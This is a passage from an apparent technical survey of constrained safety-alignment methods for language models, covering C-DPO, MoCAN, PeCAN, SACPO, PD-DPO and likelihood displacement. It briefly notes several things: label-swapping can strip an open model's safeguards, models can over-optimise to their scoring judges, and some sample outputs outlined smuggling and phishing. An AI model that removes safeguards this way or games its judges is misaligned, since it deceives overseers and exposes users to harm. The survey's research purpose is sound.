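The limit C was 0, λ started at 0.5 and the procedure ran for 15 rounds. An average cost of 2.5 would raise λ by 0.1, and an average of −2.5 would lower it by 0.1. In the published run, λ settled at about 0.4. C-DPO can then return the model from any round, so a poor final model does not affect the result. It picks the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit, which in this run came from around the eighth or ninth round.

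The sample in step 3 is large enough for adjusting λ. If costs have a standard deviation of 17, the average of 4,000 responses has a standard error between 0.27 and 0.54, depending on how similar the four responses to each prompt are. An error of that size moves λ by about 0.02 at most. The final choice of model is more sensitive to noise, because picking the highest reward under the limit favours models whose measured cost is just below it, and the true cost of one of those may be just above it.

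C-DPO uses the model's own responses only to set λ, the penalty weight on harm. The text in the training pairs never changes. If the model starts to produce half-refusals like those of Beaver-v1, their cost scores can raise λ, but the next round still trains on the old BeaverTails answers. Safe RLHF uses new responses both to update λ and to train the policy directly.

The implementation also departs from its theory. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO finds the optimal policy for r − λc if the dataset is large enough and the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model. At λ = 0.4, that model would mark A as the winner in the example above 73% of the time. To save computation, they always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner instead. A narrow win then counts as much as a large one, and changing λ affects a pair's label only if it reverses the order of the scores. With costs as widely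 spread as theirs, many pairs would have a near-certain winner anyway. At λ = 0.4, a cost difference of 20 changes the score gap by 8, so if two responses had equal rewards, the one with the lower cost would win 99.97% of the time. The shortcut matters most for close pairs, where the scoring models are also least reliable.

Liu and colleagues fitted the whole procedure on one 40 GB processor by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. The procedure still needs a DPO run in every round, and 15 rounds require 60,000 sampled responses. They also acknowledge that C-DPO needs explicit reward and cost models, so it loses one of DPO's advantages.

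Huang and colleagues also object that the update does not stop λ from falling below zero. At λ = 0.3, an average cost of −10 would take it to −0.1, and a negative λ rewards harm. Replacing negative values with zero would fix this. In the published run, λ stayed well above zero, so the omission probably didn't affect the result.

### What C-DPO achieved

Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The last column was calculated roughly, by assuming the costs are normally distributed.

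| Model | Reward | Cost | Share with cost above zero, if normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |

With λ = 0.4, C-DPO met the constraint by bringing the average cost below zero, and it kept more than half of plain DPO's gain in reward. The margin below zero is fairly thin, at between 1.6 and 3.5 standard errors, depending on how similar responses to the same prompt are.

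The selected model is nevertheless a poor choice for anyone who wants safe answers. Its estimated share of unsafe responses is more than twice that of the λ = 1 model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it produces more harmful responses. In one of their published samples, the models were asked for the steps to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The λ = 1 model discussed licences and customs declarations, while the selected model, with λ = 0.4, explained how to scout a route and hide the goods from customs officers. The problem is the limit of zero on the average harm score, and a stricter limit would have led the same algorithm to a higher λ.

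Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO gets much higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. The experiment can't attribute this difference to the algorithms, because the models had different starting points. Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, while C-DPO started from a Llama-2-7B model that they had fine-tuned on the whole BeaverTails dataset. They also used the released Beaver-v1 rather than training a version on their own data. Beaver-v1 may also have lost some reward through the possible overshoot of its cost limit described earlier.

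The same reward and cost models labelled C-DPO's training pairs and graded its test responses, so C-DPO could have learned the models' mistakes and then scored well for repeating them. The results also come from a single random seed, and no human or independent automated judge assessed the responses.

### Predicting the right price before training

C-DPO tests each value of λ by training a model with it and measuring how safe that model is. Huang and colleagues avoid this repeated training with a method they call one-shot dualization. The optimal policy for any λ is a reweighted version of the reference model, so they can estimate how safe that policy would be using only samples from the reference model.

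Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all. They used a safety score g, which is the negative of the cost. For a chosen λ, response i to a prompt receives the weight

w_i = exp((r_i + λg_i)/β) / Σ_j exp((r_j + λg_j)/β)

The sum in the denominator runs over the responses to the same prompt. Averaging g with these weights gives the predicted safety of the optimal policy, and subtracting the reference model's average gives the predicted improvement. The search raises λ when this improvement is below the required margin b and lowers it when the improvement exceeds b, but never lets λ go negative. This is gradient descent on the closed-form dual function given earlier, which is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

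The 128,000 responses are more than twice the number that C-DPO generates in 15 rounds, but a developer generates and scores them only once. The same scores can be reused for any margin and any β, and the language model needs only one training run after the search. Training took about 15 hours per model on a single 48 GB processor. Huang and colleagues estimate a saving of at least 25% over earlier methods, but that figure relies on a guess at Safe RLHF's running time. The Safe RLHF and C-DPO papers do not give running times.

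The number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts gave a stable λ for moderate margins, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins. This is probably because of how the responses are weighted. At β = 0.1, the value used in training, one extra point of r + λg multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so the best of the 128 responses usually receives nearly all the weight. With only a few responses to choose from, the best one is less safe, and the calculation compensates by raising λ.

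This also means the estimate can't account for good answers that the reference model gives much less often than once in 128 attempts. If a fully optimised policy relies on such answers, the prediction is closer to the result of choosing the best of 128 attempts than to the exact optimum.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that inaccurate scoring models can do. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the difference between the safety scores of two reference responses. The true safety improvement then falls short of the required margin by at most

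(√(1/2) + √(1/2 + D)) · ε

where D measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model. If the policy has not moved, the bound is 1.4ε. If it always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in 128 attempts, the bound is 8.7ε. A scoring model can thus be accurate on ordinary responses and still give a misleading estimate of a policy that concentrates on rare ones.

### MoCAN and PeCAN

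Huang and colleagues turned this calculation into two training methods. Model-based Constrained Alignment via dualization (MoCAN) uses separate reward and safety models. After finding λ, it scores the two responses in each recorded pair and picks the winner at random using the Bradley–Terry probability. In the serial-killer example at λ = 0.4, it would mark the refusal as the winner 73% of the time, as the theory requires. It then trains the final model on these labels with DPO.

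Preference-based Constrained Alignment via dualization (PeCAN) trains two language models with DPO, one on the "more helpful" marks and one on the "safer" marks, and uses them instead of separate scoring models. Their implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), replace r and g in both the search for λ and the relabelling. A third DPO run, starting again from the reference model, produces the policy.

An implicit reward is known only up to a constant for each prompt, so PeCAN relies on the margin-based constraint described earlier, in which that constant cancels. This lets PeCAN work without the labels h.

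The implicit rewards were also generally less well calibrated than the separate scoring models when Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by each with human choices on the test set. They give this as a partial explanation for PeCAN's slightly weaker results.

### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with MoCAN at eight values of λ and compared the predicted improvement in average safety score with the measured one:

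| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. Training at λ = 0.1 made the model less safe than Alpaca-7B, as the calculation had predicted, so setting λ too low can be worse for safety than not training.

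That is a good result for a calculation that needs no trained policy. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the same cost model supplied the scores for the prediction, the training labels and the test. In the experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues described earlier, adjusting λ after each round of training worked better than computing it once in advance. It may therefore be best to use the prediction to set a starting value for λ and then measure the trained model.

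Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare each trained model's responses with those from Alpaca-7B, using one set of prompts for safety and another for helpfulness. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they tested, which included the Safe RLHF model and DPO trained on either safety or helpfulness preferences. PeCAN was slightly behind. However, a response can be judged safer than Alpaca-7B's and still be harmful, since Alpaca-7B gives many harmful answers.

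In the published samples, when asked how to write a phishing email, the λ = 2 MoCAN model replied that this was not legally possible, then described how such emails copy a company's formatting and create a sense of urgency. PeCAN, at λ = 3.2 and β = 0.025, avoided giving instructions, but its replies were sometimes ungrammatical. For example, one reply to a user who wanted to punch a colleague began "I don against advise".

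### A second team's results

Kim and colleagues retrained both methods with the public code, starting from Alpaca-7B and using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K as before. They scored helpfulness and harmlessness on the same scales as for SafeDPO.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% | 4.33 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% | 3.94 |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% | −0.38 |
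| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% | −0.24 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% | −0.91 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% | −1.59 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% | −1.64 |

SafeDPO gave harmless responses 97.2% of the time and scored 4.86 for helpfulness. It was safer and more helpful than PeCAN with either of PeCAN's two higher penalties on harm. MoCAN was more helpful than SafeDPO, but at least half of its responses were unsafe.

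PeCAN's much higher harmless ratio is consistent with the original ranking. The two methods measure r and g in different units, so the same λ weights safety differently in each. The fairest comparison is between PeCAN at λ = 0.15 and MoCAN at λ = 2.0, which had almost the same harmless ratio. In that comparison, MoCAN was slightly better on all three measures, in line with the original results.

Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness, from 0.1 to 2.0 improved MoCAN's harmlessness by a surprisingly small 1.4 points, against about 6.4 in the original experiment. One possible reason is that the two teams used different judges. Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN with the v1.0 reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which had also labelled its training data. Kim and colleagues used later "unified" versions. A model that had learned the v1.0 models' mistakes would score worse under a different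 judge.

Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF had over-optimised for scoring models almost identical to the v1.0 judges. Under the v1.0 reward model, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10, while SafeDPO scored 1.3. This advantage disappeared under the unified models and GPT-4.

The change of judge is a weaker explanation for MoCAN's safety results, though. Kim and colleagues scored five other models, including Safe RLHF, with both cost models, and no harmless ratio differed by more than about 4 points. The unified model does give a narrower range of costs, and the harmlessness gap between SafeDPO and DPO trained on helpfulness was 8.2 points under it, compared with 11.2 under v1.0. But shrinking MoCAN's original improvement in the same proportion would still leave about 4.7 points, more than three times what Kim and colleagues observed.

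Differences in training are therefore more likely, unless MoCAN learned errors specific to the v1.0 cost model that Safe RLHF did not. Software versions, the choice of β and ordinary variation between runs could all contribute. Kim and colleagues list only one result for each setting. Scoring their MoCAN models with the v1.0 cost model would help to settle the question. If the models then looked safe, the cause would be the judge; otherwise, it would be the training. Until then, MoCAN's original safety gains are less certain than the close match between prediction and measurement suggests.

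### MODPO and fixed weights

*Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which uses the same kind of combined score but has no limit to satisfy. The developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and trains for w · r − (1 − w) · c. Dividing by w gives r − λc with λ = (1 − w)/w, so equal weights give λ = 1, and a weight of 0.71 on helpfulness gives λ ≈ 0.4. The same division turns a penalty of β into β/w, so changing the weight also changes how close the model stays to its reference.

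MODPO keeps the recorded preferences and puts the price in the loss. The derivation is the one given for *BSO*, with the numerical cost λc in place of the fixed penalty K · h, and it leads to the loss

−E[ log σ( u + λ(c_w − c_l) ) ]

Here u is again the gap in implicit rewards, but calculated with the rescaled penalty. The loss requires a cost model but no reward model, because the recorded choices indicate helpfulness. A developer can also reverse the roles, training on the "safer" marks and using a reward model for the extra term.

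In theory, MODPO and relabelling lead to the same policy at the same λ and β. With only one recorded choice per pair, they can behave very differently, just as the unswapped loss in *BSO* and SafeDPO's loss do. In the serial-killer example, the harmful answer, B, is the recorded winner, and at λ = 0.4 the extra term is 0.4 × 15 = 6. At the start of training, the pair therefore has a gradient weight of σ(−6), or 0.0025, and pushes the model slightly towards the harmful answer. Relabelling makes the refusal the winner and gives the pair a weight of 0.5. MODPO would learn to prefer the refusal, as intended, only if the data also included choices from the rare annotators who found it more helpful, about 7 in 1,000 with these rewards.

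A fixed weight is enough when a developer wants to see the range of possible compromises, since training at several weights produces some models that are more helpful and others that are more cautious. To enforce a limit on harm, the developer must measure each model's harmfulness and keep the most helpful model that stays within the limit. C-DPO selects its final model the same way, but it uses each measurement to decide which weight to try next.

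## Training for helpfulness first and safety second

C-DPO and MODPO both combine reward and cost into one score before they train the policy. A developer can instead train for helpfulness with ordinary DPO and then train the resulting model for safety. In theory, the second stage need not undo the first, because with the right coefficient in the second stage, the two together produce exactly the policy that is best for r − λc.

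### Splitting the optimal policy into two steps

The optimal policy for r − λc is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this equals

π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β)

The first two factors are, up to a normalising constant, the optimum of training on helpfulness alone. Call that policy π_r. Then

π_λ(y|x) = π_r(y|x) · exp(−λc(x,y)/β) / Y(x)

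where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier three-answer example, β was 1 and the helpfulness-trained policy gave the refusal, the safe help and the harmful help probabilities of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.73. At λ = 0.56, the new factor multiplies the two safe answers by 1.75 and the harmful one by 0.33. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33, the same as when the whole problem was solved at once.

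The reweighted policy also solves an RLHF problem of its own, in which −c is the reward, π_r is the reference model and β/λ is the strength of the penalty. The derivation of DPO therefore works a second time. If y_b is the safer response in a pair and y_a the more harmful one, the second-stage loss is

L₂ = −E[ log σ( (β/λ) log(π_θ(y_b|x)/π_r(y_b|x)) − (β/λ) log(π_θ(y_a|x)/π_r(y_a|x)) ) ]

With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the coefficient β/λ is 0.05. A smaller coefficient lets the second stage move further from the helpful model.

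The serial-killer question shows how the effects of the two stages add up. The detailed answer B had a reward 5 points higher and a cost 15 points higher than the refusal A. The first stage shifts the log-odds towards B by 5/0.1 = 50, and the second shifts them towards A by 15/0.05 = 300, for a net shift of 250 towards A. Training once on r − 2c gives the same result, because A scores 12 and B scores −13, a difference of 25, and 25/0.1 = 250.

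The identity requires the KL penalty, because other measures of distance from the reference model don't generally give exponentials that multiply in this way. It also requires the first stage to reach its optimum. The second stage can't supply helpfulness that the first failed to learn, because its pairs record only which answer is safer. Those pairs also can't determine λ, because comparisons don't establish where zero lies on the cost scale.

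### SACPO

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) turns the identity into a training method called SACPO. The first stage trains on the "more helpful" marks, and the second trains on the "safer" marks with the first-stage model as the reference. The second stage is the DPO-HARMLESS baseline with a different reference model and coefficient, and like that baseline it ignores the safety labels h. A developer with several safety criteria can add a stage for each, with its own λ, because the exponents still add together.

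Kim and colleagues count the extra training phase as a drawback, but training in two stages lets SACPO use datasets with entirely different prompts for helpfulness and safety. C-DPO and MODPO, by contrast, need data that cover both criteria for the same responses. With SACPO, the developer can also test the model after the first stage before starting the second.

The stages can also use different losses. Wachi and colleagues tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each response instead of a preference pair. KTO raises the implicit reward of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, relative to a reference point equal to β times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model.

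In their main experiments, Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF data, with β = 0.1 in the first stage and a range of values for β/λ in the second. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, using 129 harmless prompts to judge helpfulness and 83 red-team prompts to judge harmlessness. The researchers used separate prompts for the two judgements because GPT-4 had rated some cautious models as more helpful than the researchers did.

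DPO on helpfulness made the model more helpful, and DPO on safety then made it much more harmless but slightly less helpful. Changing β/λ shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting models also beat the Safe RLHF models on both measures. With 83 prompts, however, a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the second stage works, but not to choose between neighbouring values of β/λ.

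KTO followed by DPO also performed well, but DPO followed by KTO did significantly worse than using DPO for both stages. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training and leave the reason to future work. This limits the method's flexibility where it would be most useful, because KTO is the loss designed for yes-or-no labels, which are the most dependable part of these datasets.

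### Does the order matter?

In theory the order makes no difference, since the two factors can be multiplied either way round. In practice, training for safety first gave broadly comparable models. The clearest exception was a run in which the second stage, for helpfulness, had a coefficient of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to represent the right policy, or that DPO did not fully optimise it.

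Different training settings may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. When safety came first, both stages used a coefficient of 0.01, so together they targeted the optimum for r − c with β = 0.01. When helpfulness came first, β was 0.1, and a safety coefficient of 0.01 meant λ = 10. The two runs therefore had different targets, and even perfect training would have produced different models. A fair test of the order would use 0.01 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness in both runs.

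### P-SACPO and averaged weights

SACPO doesn't find λ, and a developer who tries several values has to repeat the second stage for each. Wachi and colleagues advise against adjusting λ during training, because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and every adjustment requires more optimisation. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains one deliberately over-cautious model with a large multiplier, λ_max, and averages its weights with those of the first-stage model:

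θ = q · θ_cautious + (1 − q) · θ_helpful

The cautious model was trained with a coefficient of 0.01, which makes λ_max = 10, and the values tried for q were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Averaging requires no further training, so making each candidate takes little compute, but the developer still has to measure how safe each one is.

The theory does offer an exact way of moving between the two policies, which is to average log-probabilities:

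π_helpful^(1−q) · π_cautious^q ∝ π_r · exp(−qλ_max c/β)

This is the optimal policy for λ = qλ_max. Averaging weights would give the same policy if every response's log-probability changed linearly as the weights moved from one model to the other. That is a reasonable approximation for small changes to a network, but it hasn't been proved for changes as large as those made by DPO. If it held, the three mixtures would match SACPO runs with λ = 2.5, 5 and 7.5, or coefficients of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.013. Training those three models and comparing them with the mixtures would show how good the approximation is.

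The guarantees for SACPO therefore do not apply to P-SACPO. A mixture may violate the safety limit, and even if it meets the limit, another policy that also meets it may be more helpful.

In the experiments, P-SACPO did better than averaging two models trained separately, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Judging by the formula, this may be because averaging the separate models' log-probabilities at q = 0.5 would halve the reward term, which only one of them contains. Both models in P-SACPO were trained for helpfulness, so their average keeps the full reward term and shrinks only the cost term.

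### Primal-dual DPO

Du and colleagues do adjust λ. Their method, primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), trains a helpful model π_r once with ordinary DPO, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the safety pairs using the current λ.
2. Sample responses from that policy and estimate their average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.

To derive the loss for the first step, they solve the expression for the optimal policy for the cost:

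c = (1/λ) · (r − β log(π/π_ref) − β log Z)

They put this into the Bradley–Terry model of which response people find more harmful, where the Z term cancels as it does in DPO. The reward is still unknown, so they replace it with the implicit reward of the helpful model, β log(π_r/π_ref). The argument of the logistic function is then

(1/λ) · [ β log(π_r(y_a|x)/π_ref(y_a|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_a|x)/π_ref(y_a|x)) − β log(π_r(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)) + β log(π_θ(y_b|x)/π_ref(y_b|x)) ]

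In the first two terms, π_ref appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving −β log(π_θ(y_a|x)/π_r(y_a|x)). The last two terms likewise reduce to β log(π_θ(y_b|x)/π_r(y_b|x)). Dividing by λ gives exactly the argument in L₂ above. The loss that Du and colleagues call a rearranged Lagrangian DPO objective is therefore the same as SACPO's second-stage loss when that stage uses DPO. PD-DPO's new contributions are the procedure for learning λ and bounds on the result.

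The cancellation also saves memory. The loss as first written requires both the original reference model and π_r, but the simplified version requires only π_r, so it takes no more memory than plain DPO.

The two methods may start the second stage from different models. Du and colleagues describe this stage as fine-tuning the SFT model, while SACPO continues from the model already trained for helpfulness. The optimum is the same, but a policy that starts from the SFT weights has to recover the first stage's helpfulness through its reference model, using only the responses in the safety pairs.

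### Estimating cost from repeated labels

To set the zero point of the cost scale, PD-DPO collects yes-or-no safety labels on the policy's own responses. It assumes that an annotator marks a response with cost c as unsafe with probability σ(c). Several annotators label each response, and the share p who call it unsafe gives an estimate of its cost, log(p/(1 − p)). The estimate is 1.39 if eight out of ten annotators call the response unsafe, and −2.20 if only one does. The algorithm averages these estimates over all the sampled responses.

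The estimate becomes infinite when all the annotators agree. If all ten call a response safe, the formula gives minus infinity, and so does the average for the whole sample. This would happen often, since ten annotators would all agree about 98% of the time on a response with a cost of −6. The theorem avoids the problem by requiring a very large number of labels. If costs range from −6 to 6, the error bound requires more than 2 million labels per response for 1,000 responses in each of ten rounds, not counting a further term for the number of possible responses. A practical fix is to add half a label to both the safe and unsafe counts before taking the logarithm, so that ten safe labels give an estimate of −3.0.

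The method infers cost from how much annotators disagree, so it measures how obvious a harm is, which is only loosely connected to how serious it is. A mild insult that everyone recognises as unsafe would get a high cost, while dangerous but subtle advice that divides annotators would get a cost near zero.

With the limit set at 0, the update for λ is

λ_new = λ + η · (estimated average cost), kept between 0 and 2ρ

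Here ρ is the upper bound on the best λ described earlier. The step size η is λ₁/(C_max√K), where λ₁ is the starting value of λ, C_max is the largest possible size of a cost and K is the number of rounds. With λ₁ = 1, C_max = 6 and K = 25, an average cost of 3 raises λ by 0.1. This update keeps λ at or above zero, whereas C-DPO's allows negative values. Because the loss divides by λ, an implementation needs a special case for λ = 0, where the right policy is the helpful model.

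### What Du and colleagues tested

Collecting new labels in every round is expensive, so the experiments use two simpler versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 with β = 0.1, which is the same as SACPO's second stage with coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.025. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and trains for 20 steps, which take less than an hour, updating λ with scores from the Safe RLHF project's public "unified" cost model. This adaptive version therefore depends on a third trained model, although the main argument for PD-DPO is that it needs only two.

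The fixed versions with λ from 2 to 4 did better than the released SACPO model on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, as scored by the v1.0 reward and cost models. They were about level with P-SACPO and behind Beaver-v3. The released SACPO model has a coefficient of 0.025, the same as PD-DPO at λ = 4, so the loss can't explain the difference between those two. The two models were trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, and perhaps from different starting weights, and the comparison reflects these choices more than the methods.

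An ablation at λ = 3 tested how much the first stage contributes. Training π_r on all of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs gave a final reward of 0.14, and using 1% of them gave −0.69. Harmlessness, the negative of average cost, rose from 10.6 to 12.1 as the data shrank. The helpful model has the effect the theory predicts, but removing 99% of its data lowered the reward by less than one point. At this λ, the safety stage seems to determine most of the final model's behaviour.

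The evidence for learning λ is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version improved significantly on the λ = 2 model and also beat P-SACPO. Their ablations, on the same test set and with the same judges, give these scores:

| Version | Limit on average cost | Harmlessness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive λ | 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive λ | 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
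| Adaptive λ | 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive λ | 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |
| Fixed λ = 3 | – | 10.60 | 0.14 |

At 1.495, the limit that Du and colleagues chose for their main results, the adaptive model is more than 10 points worse than the fixed one on both measures. The results are also implausibly sensitive to the limit. Raising it by 0.005 increased the reward by 5.7 points, and raising it by 0.2 increased the average cost by 8.1. Training and scoring used different cost models, but that could hardly explain why the cost rose about forty times as much as the limit. Either the table contains an error or the adaptive runs were not tracking their limit. Until that is settled, the only clear evidence comes from the fixed versions, which do not learn λ.

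### What the guarantees assume

Both papers prove limits on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best reward and exceed the safety limit. Both proofs rely on the Bradley–Terry model for pairwise data and on Slater's condition. The remaining assumptions differ:

| Method | Multiplier λ | Data coverage | Reward and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | Must be close to the right value | Needed | Linear functions of known features |
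| P-SACPO | No bound | No bound | No bound |
| PD-DPO | Learned, given an upper bound ρ | Needed | A separate value for every prompt and response |
| Online PD-DPO | Learned, given an upper bound ρ | Collected during training | A separate value for every prompt and response |

SACPO's bounds contain an exponential factor that grows with the error in λ. If β is 0.1 and the features and weights have a size of at most 1, an error of 0.05 can multiply the bound by about 2.7, and an error of 0.5 can multiply it by about 22,000. The theorem confines λ to the range given by Slater's condition, so Du and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they object that the error can be unbounded. Their objection still matters in practice because SACPO has no procedure for reducing the error. A developer could start from the λ that Huang and colleagues estimate before training, although most versions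 of their method require separate scoring models.

PD-DPO replaces the error in λ with a term that shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Cutting this term tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, each with its own DPO run. Other terms shrink as people label more responses and as more annotators label each response. Zhang and colleagues warn that iterative primal–dual methods often fail to converge. PD-DPO's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only a randomly chosen round.

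The larger problem is that the bound is small only if the dataset covers the responses that the optimal policy and all the trained policies are likely to give. In a tabular setting, every prompt–response pair has its own unrelated value, so a comparison between two refusals gives no information about a third that differs by one word. The bound also contains the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, which for a language model makes it too large to be informative. The guarantee does show that the algorithm is sound in a small, fully explored problem, which is more than C-DPO's theory establishes for its changing λ.

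### Collecting new comparisons during training

Du and colleagues also propose an online version that gathers the missing data itself. In each round, the current policy and a fixed baseline policy answer the same new prompts. People judge which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. The algorithm adds these judgements to the two datasets, then retrains the helpful model and the final policy.

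Both losses include an exploration bonus, which is large where the data are thin. The bonus treats poorly covered responses as more helpful and less harmful than currently estimated, so the policy becomes more likely to produce them. As people judge these responses, the bonus shrinks. Such optimism is standard in reinforcement learning, but in safety training it means deliberately producing text whose harmfulness is unknown. That may be acceptable with hired annotators but would be hard to justify with live users.

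Du and colleagues present the online bound as the first for this problem that doesn't depend on the coverage of the original data. The bound relies on a condition on the baseline policy that can't be met as written. In every direction, differences between the policy's answers and the baseline's must carry at least a fixed positive fraction, L, of the information in the baseline's answers themselves. This fails for the direction that adds the same amount to every response's value. The amount cancels in the differences, so they carry no information about that direction, while the baseline's answers do. L would therefore have to be zero, but the condition requires it to be positive and the bound divides by it. A corrected proof might exclude that direction, since comparisons never measure it.

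The amount of data required is another obstacle. For ten rounds and a regularisation parameter of 1, the algorithm's formula gives about 360,000 new pairs per round, even with a single prompt and ten-token responses, whereas Safe RLHF used about 30,000. The experiments cover only the offline versions, so the online one remains theoretical.

### Starting from an existing open model

The second stage needs only a helpful reference model, which someone else may already have trained. Both Wachi et al. and Du et al. cite the availability of good open models as an advantage of this approach. The method requires access to the model's weights and the probabilities it assigns to given responses, so it can't use a model available only as a chat service.

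In principle, the second stage can start from almost any open model. Rafailov and colleagues proved for DPO that a model can be read as the optimum for some reward, so the second stage finds the best trade-off between that implicit reward and low cost. Whether this is useful depends on what the original developers rewarded. If they trained the model to flatter users, flattery will count as part of helpfulness, and the second stage will preserve it wherever it is harmless.

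The developer usually won't know which β, or even which training method, produced the model. But the second-stage loss depends only on the ratio β/λ, so the developer can tune that ratio directly, measuring safety and helpfulness at each setting, without identifying λ. If the model has already had safety training, its implicit reward includes a penalty for harm, and the second stage adds to it. A coefficient that suited Alpaca-7B could then make the model far too cautious.

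An open model suits this role best when it is clearly helpful, already gives safe and useful answers to some risky prompts, and writes in a style close to that of the safety pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF responses come from models in the Alpaca family. A much stronger model would rarely produce either response in such a pair, so training it to prefer one may do little to change the harmful answers it does give. Sampling new responses from the open model and having people or a classifier mark the safer one would bring the data closer to the set-up for which DPO was derived.

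Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the same idea can make a model less safe. Someone who swaps the marks in the safety pairs can use the second stage to remove an open model's safeguards with little compute, while keeping most of its helpfulness.

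## How training goes wrong and how to notice

DPO training logs usually show the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, and the average gap between the two rewards. Both measures can improve steadily while the model becomes less safe, because the loss depends only on the gap. Most known failures can affect any form of DPO, but a safety constraint adds others, mainly by turning a wrong label into a strong training signal.

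### Both responses become less likely

In the serial-killer example, the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the harmful answer −42. Suppose training lowers these to −60 and −162. With β = 0.1, the gap u is 10, so the loss is almost zero even though the model is now about 500 million times less likely to produce that refusal than it was at the start.

Training can make preferred responses less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as refusals in different words. A developer can detect it by plotting the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses separately. If the average reward of the preferred responses is below zero, they have become less likely, on average, than under the reference model.

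Safety labels don't prevent the likelihood of preferred responses from falling. *Suan* tracked this likelihood while fine-tuning Gemma-2 and found that it fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO. SafeDPO's margin may prolong the fall because it makes training on mixed pairs last longer.

Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem even with one prompt and one-token responses. They trained three models with DPO to prefer one token to another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

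| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also Yes |

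Pairs of similar tokens caused the worst results, which Razin and colleagues explain using the model's geometry. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. No minus Never is +1, so training the model to prefer No to Never moves the state towards Yes.

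If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, moving the state by two units changes them to 24%, 0.4% and 76%. The odds of No against Never have risen from 8.5 to 63, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually outputs Yes.

### Harmful answers gain the lost probability

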